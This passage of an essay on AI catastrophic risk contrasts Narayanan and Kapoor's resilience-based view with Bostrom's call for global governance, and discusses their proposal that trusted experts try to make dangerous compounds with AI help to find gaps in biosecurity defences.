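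Resilience also can't protect anyone until it exists. In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan wrote of catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." In their 2026 essay, he and Kapoor called governments' record on resilience "underwhelming" and blamed slow policymaking in the United States. Bostrom's remedy is at least as demanding, since it needs governments to cooperate worldwide and would give them powers they could abuse.

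Kapoor and Narayanan themselves propose an exercise that would test part of the dispute over biology. Trusted experts would try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, in order to find gaps in the defences. If the experts repeatedly failed at the later steps, the case for relying on those steps would be stronger. If they succeeded, suppliers could close the gaps the experts had used. Either result would help researchers estimate how often the defences fail, but not how many people a failure would harm.
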